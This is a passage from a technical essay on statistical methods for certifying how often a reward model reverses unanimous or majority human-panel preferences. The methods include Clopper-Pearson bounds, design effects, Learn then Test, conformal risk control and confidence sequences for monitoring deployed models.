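s ≥ (A − c) / (1 − c).

For panels of five, c is 59%. Only about a quarter of the panel verdicts in the Habermas Machine data are unanimous, which is below c, so the formula gives no positive lower bound on s. With panels of 30, c falls to 4.2%. If the developer shows 200 separate pairs to panels of 30 and 60 of the panels are unanimous, then s is at least 20% and viol_0.9 is at most 0.62%, with a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each estimate. With 95% confidence overall, the reward then reverses at most about 3% (0.62% / 20%) of the near-unanimous pairs.

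This step is needed because the share of unanimous panels that the reward contradicts describes small panels, not the population. If 250 of 1,000 panels of five are unanimous and the reward contradicts none, the upper bound on that share is 1.2%. But many of those unanimous panels may come from pairs on which only 70% or 80% of the population agrees.

### Why the bound for majorities stays loose

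A similar argument works for bare majorities, and the earlier papers do not state this one either. Let M be the probability that the reward fails to favour the response chosen by most of a fresh panel with an odd number of members. If the reward reverses the population's majority on a pair, the panel's majority agrees with the population at least half the time, so the reward fails to favour the panel's choice at least half the time. The violation rate for all strict majorities is therefore at most 2M.

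This bound can be large even for a reward that always matches the population majority. With panels of five and 60% support on every pair, such a reward has M = 31.7%, because the panel's majority differs from the population's that often. The developer can then certify only that the reward reverses at most 63% of majorities.

Panels of 101 would lower M to about 2% and the bound to 4%. But on a pair where one response has 51% support, such a panel still picks the wrong side 42% of the time. A developer who cares about majorities should therefore choose a threshold such as 70% and count only events in which a large share of the panel contradicts the reward.

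### Annotators who label many pairs

The exact bounds require independent trials, so 1,000 prompts with panels of five need 5,000 different people. Developers usually ask fewer people to label more pairs each. The labels are then correlated, because someone whose preferences differ from the reward model's rankings will disagree with them repeatedly.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each person gives m labels and the correlation between two labels from the same person is ρ, the effective number of labels is the actual number divided by

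1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose 100 people each label 50 pairs, and whether the reward model contradicts a label has a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person. The design effect is 5.9, so the 5,000 labels carry about as much information as 850 independent ones. If each person labelled 500 pairs instead, the effective number would rise only to about 980, and it could never exceed 1,000 without recruiting more people.

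A common approximation is to put the effective numbers into the Clopper-Pearson formula, but the resulting bound no longer has an exact guarantee. If the reward contradicts 50 of the 5,000 labels, the upper bound is 1.3% when the labels are treated as independent and 1.8% after the adjustment. When there are no events, the data can't be used to estimate the correlation between events, so the developer has to assume a value.

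Labels on the same prompt are also correlated. If five of the 100 people label each of 1,000 prompts, and two labels on one prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect rises to 1 + 49 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 = 7.1, which reduces the 5,000 labels to about 700 effective ones. Two-way clustering estimates both effects from the data. It calculates the variance with labels grouped by annotator and again with labels grouped by prompt, adds the two, and subtracts the variance calculated without grouping, which the sum counts twice.

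Art Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap does the same job by simulation. It resamples the annotators and the prompts separately, each with replacement. A label's weight is the number of times its annotator was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the reversal rate would vary with other annotators and prompts. Both methods are approximations that need a reasonable number of annotators and events, so neither can replace the exact bound when a test finds no events.

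These corrections greatly understate the risk of reusing one panel for every prompt. Suppose 10% of the population always disagrees with everyone else on the pairs that the reward gets wrong. With a fresh panel of five for each prompt, 59% of such pairs produce a unanimous panel and reveal the mistake. A single reused panel has a 41% chance of including someone from the 10%, in which case it will never be unanimous on those pairs and the developer will see no events, however many prompts they test. With a reused panel, a clean result certifies only that the reward rarely contradicts those five people when they agree.

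Using several fixed panels only partly solves the problem. If 20 panels of five each judge 50 different prompts and no events occur, the worst-case bound on U_5 is 14%, compared with 0.30% for 1,000 fresh panels. The bound is this high because 14% of possible panels could produce an event on every prompt, and all 20 sampled panels could have come from the other 86%.

### Choosing among several models

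Developers often test many versions of a model and deploy the best one. The exact bound then no longer holds for that version, because it may have won by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice into a series of hypothesis tests. The developer supplies a list of candidate models or settings, a limit α on the error rate, an allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails, and a sample of independent test cases. For each candidate, the developer calculates how likely a result at least that good would be if the true error rate were just above α. The method returns the candidates that pass, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them meet the limit. The developer can then pick any of them, even using the same test data.

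If the goal is a viol_0.9 of at most 1%, U_5 must be at most 0.59%. If the true U_5 were 0.59%, a test on 1,000 prompts would show no events 0.27% of the time, at most one event 1.9% of the time and at most two events 6.6% of the time. A developer who tests one model with δ = 5% can therefore accept it with one event but not with two. With 20 models, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each to 0.25%, so even a model with no events fails, because 0.27% is above that threshold.

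Fixed sequence testing avoids this loss. The developer orders the models before looking at the test votes, perhaps by their accuracy on separate data, then tests each in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. If the first five models have at most one event each and the sixth has two, the developer certifies the first five. No correction is needed because the procedure can certify a bad model only if the first bad model in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. A poor ordering doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it may stop the procedure before it reaches a good model.

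The choice of probability formula matters for rare events. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives Hoeffding's formula as an option for this kind of test. For 1,000 prompts without an event and a limit of 0.59%, Hoeffding's formula gives a p-value of 93%, while the exact binomial formula gives 0.27%. To certify a single model, a developer would need about 43,000 prompts without an event under Hoeffding's formula, compared with 506 under the exact formula.

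Learn then Test can also certify a model that sometimes abstains. Suppose a developer uses the reward model only when the rewards of two responses differ by more than a threshold, and sends the other pairs to a person. If 600 of 1,000 test pairs exceed the threshold and none produces an event, then among pairs above the threshold, U_5 is at most 0.5% and the rate of reversals at 90% support is at most 0.84%. To compare several thresholds, the developer treats each one as a candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the exact binomial formula in the same way for an image classifier, with 5,000 test images and a 15% limit on errors.

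A developer may want to limit several rates, such as reversals at 90% support and at 70% support. For each candidate, the method takes the largest of the separate probabilities, so a candidate passes only if it meets every limit. Adding limits requires no further correction. In an experiment with two limits on an image classifier and δ set to 10%, one of the methods exceeded a limit in 10% of random splits of the data, close to the maximum allowed.

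Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a bound that holds for every setting at once, like the VC bounds, and found that it performed poorly in practice.

### Guarantees on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. The developer supplies a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, a loss between 0 and B that never rises with λ, and n test cases. The method picks the smallest λ for which

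(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof assumes only that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the trained model must stay fixed and that the cases must be exchangeable given its training data.

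For a reward model, λ could be a threshold on the reward gap, with pairs at or below it sent to a person. The loss is 1 if the gap exceeds λ and a panel of five unanimously contradicts the reward, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ sends more pairs to a person and never increases the loss. With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.5%, the method accepts any threshold that produces at most four losses. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound for four losses is 0.9%, so a developer who wants high confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would have to allow fewer.

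The difference arises because the expectation averages over the random choice of test cases as well as the next case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses. A developer who draws an easy test sample may get a rate above α. In a tumour segmentation experiment with a 10% limit and 1,000 test images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits had a measured loss above 10%. That is consistent with the guarantee, but a developer who deploys one model may want more assurance.

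The loss must also never rise with λ. The share of errors among confident comparisons does not meet this condition, because raising λ can remove more correct comparisons than wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit is set. They address this by replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any higher one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies losses that can rise with λ, and Learn then Test also covers them.

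### Bounds on the worst outcomes

A model can do well on average but badly on a group of prompts or users. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies these methods to system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every user message. The developer supplies candidate system prompts, a loss for each response, a limit and a validation sample drawn independently from the deployment distribution. The developer also chooses what to limit, such as the mean loss, a high percentile, the average over the worst cases or the inequality of losses across users. With probability at least 1 − δ, every system prompt that the method returns meets the limit.

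In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues required 92.5% of a chatbot's responses to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. They tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. The system prompt with the highest average reward failed this requirement on separate test data, while the one with the highest reward among those that passed met it.

They also extended the method to a change in the mix of queries. They estimated the density ratio between ordinary and adversarial queries, using 40,000 scored queries and 38,961 unscored adversarial ones, then kept each ordinary query with a probability proportional to its ratio, so that the remaining sample resembled the adversarial one. The bound from the ordinary data was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median toxicity of 0.00083 on adversarial queries. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was about 19 times the actual value. The correction assumes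 that the mix of queries changes but the distribution of losses for any given query does not.

A classifier supplied the toxicity scores in these experiments, so the guarantee covers those scores and not people's judgements. To certify a social choice axiom, a developer would have to replace the scores with votes from fresh panels of annotators.

### High-confidence constraints during RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a held-out test into training. They fit a reward model to comparisons for helpfulness and a "cost model" to separate comparisons for harmfulness. They then split the prompts into training and test sets.

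Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a limit. The margin makes the policy more likely to pass the later test. In that test, the policy answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

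The proof assumes independent test cases, a normally distributed sample mean and the same distribution of prompts in testing and deployment. Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption if the costs are bounded.

In 30 trials with a small language model and an allowed failure rate of δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe policy. If the trials were independent, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just within the target, but they resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every policy also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one. The algorithm was also compared with an earlier method, Safe RLHF, at five cost limits, with a single trial at each. It met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the algorithm's responses more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts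 and Safe RLHF's more helpful on 30.

The guarantee concerns the cost model, and is hard to relate to human judgements for two reasons. First, the limit applies to an average, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Second, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Bradley-Terry training depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could push a policy that counted as safe over the limit. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out.

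A developer could keep the test's structure but instead count how often a fresh panel unanimously prefers a reference answer to the policy's response even though the reward model favours the policy's response. The exact binomial bound would then replace the t-test.

The guarantee covers one attempt. If a policy fails and the developer retrains it, testing again on the same prompts gives a bad policy another chance to pass. One solution is to allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first attempt and halve it for each later one, so that the total is at most 5%. For a limit of 0.59% on U_5, the first attempt then needs 623 clean prompts and the fifth needs 1,091. The developer can reuse the same prompts only if they learn nothing from the test except that the policy failed, so they need new prompts if they study the failures and train on them.

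### Monitoring a deployed model

A test before release covers only the prompts and responses of that period. A developer can keep sampling live prompts and collecting votes, but repeatedly recalculating an ordinary 95% bound can raise the probability of falsely declaring success above 5%. Suppose U_5 is exactly 0.59%, and the developer plans to declare success as soon as the bound falls below that value. They can do so after 506 prompts with no events, after about 800 with one event, or after about 1,070 with two. The probability of a false declaration reaches about 9% by the third of these points and continues to rise with further checks.

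A confidence sequence solves this by giving bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the developer can check them at any time. We can build one by keeping a score that starts at 1. To test whether U_5 is at least 0.59%, we compare that rate with a hoped-for rate of 0.1%. A clean prompt multiplies the score by 0.999/0.9941, or about 1.005, and an event multiplies it by 0.1/0.59, or about 0.17.

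If the true rate is 0.59% or more, the score does not increase on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer who sees it reach 20 can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.59%. Reaching 20 takes 609 prompts if there are no events, and each event adds about 360 prompts. Running such a test for every possible rate, and keeping the rates that are not rejected, gives the confidence sequence. After 1,000 prompts with no events, a standard version that averages over all possible alternative rates gives an upper bound of 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for a test whose length the developer fixed in advance.

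The same method can raise an alarm when a model gets worse. We compare an acceptable rate of 0.59% with a bad rate of 3%, so an event multiplies the score by about 5 and a clean prompt multiplies it by 0.976. As long as U_5 stays at or below 0.59%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 150 prompts on average. A long clean period brings the score close to zero, which delays the alarm, so developers may want to restart the test whenever they change the policy. Each restart can add up to 5 percentage points to the overall chance of a false alarm, unless they divide the error probability among the tests.

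### Measuring the axioms on held-out panels

Nasipuri and colleagues report only in-sample violations, but the dataset and their code are public, so other researchers could run a held-out test. They would fit the reward to 500 panels as before, then pick one random pair from each of the 2,210 unused panels. About 550 of those pairs should be unanimous. The table shows what researchers could conclude from different results at 95% confidence, if the panels are independent and represent the population.

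| Unanimous pairs reversed, out of about 550 | Bound on U_5 | Bound on viol_0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.14% | 0.23% |
| **12, close to Bradley-Terry's in-sample rate** | 0.88% | 1.5% |
| **55, or 10%** | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| **275, as expected from coin flips** | 14% | 23% |

If some people served on several panels, the trials would be correlated and the researchers would have to resample people as well as topics. The result would also apply only to topics and statements like those in the dataset.

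The same data could settle whether LP3 respects unanimous preferences better than Bradley-Terry training, since the in-sample answer depended on the number of features. A paired comparison would use only the held-out unanimous pairs that the two rewards rank differently. If there were 40 such pairs and LP3 got 28 right, the probability of LP3 doing at least that well would be under 1% if each reward were equally likely to be right on each pair.

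Held-out tests would be even easier in Nasipuri and colleagues' simulations. In one, 11 simulated voters rank 50 candidates with 25 normally distributed features, and the votes scatter around the ranking that a known linear utility produces. The researchers could draw another 50 candidates and a new set of voters from the same distributions with almost no effort. They could also vary how much the voters disagree and check whether LP3's in-sample advantage holds on the new draws at each level.
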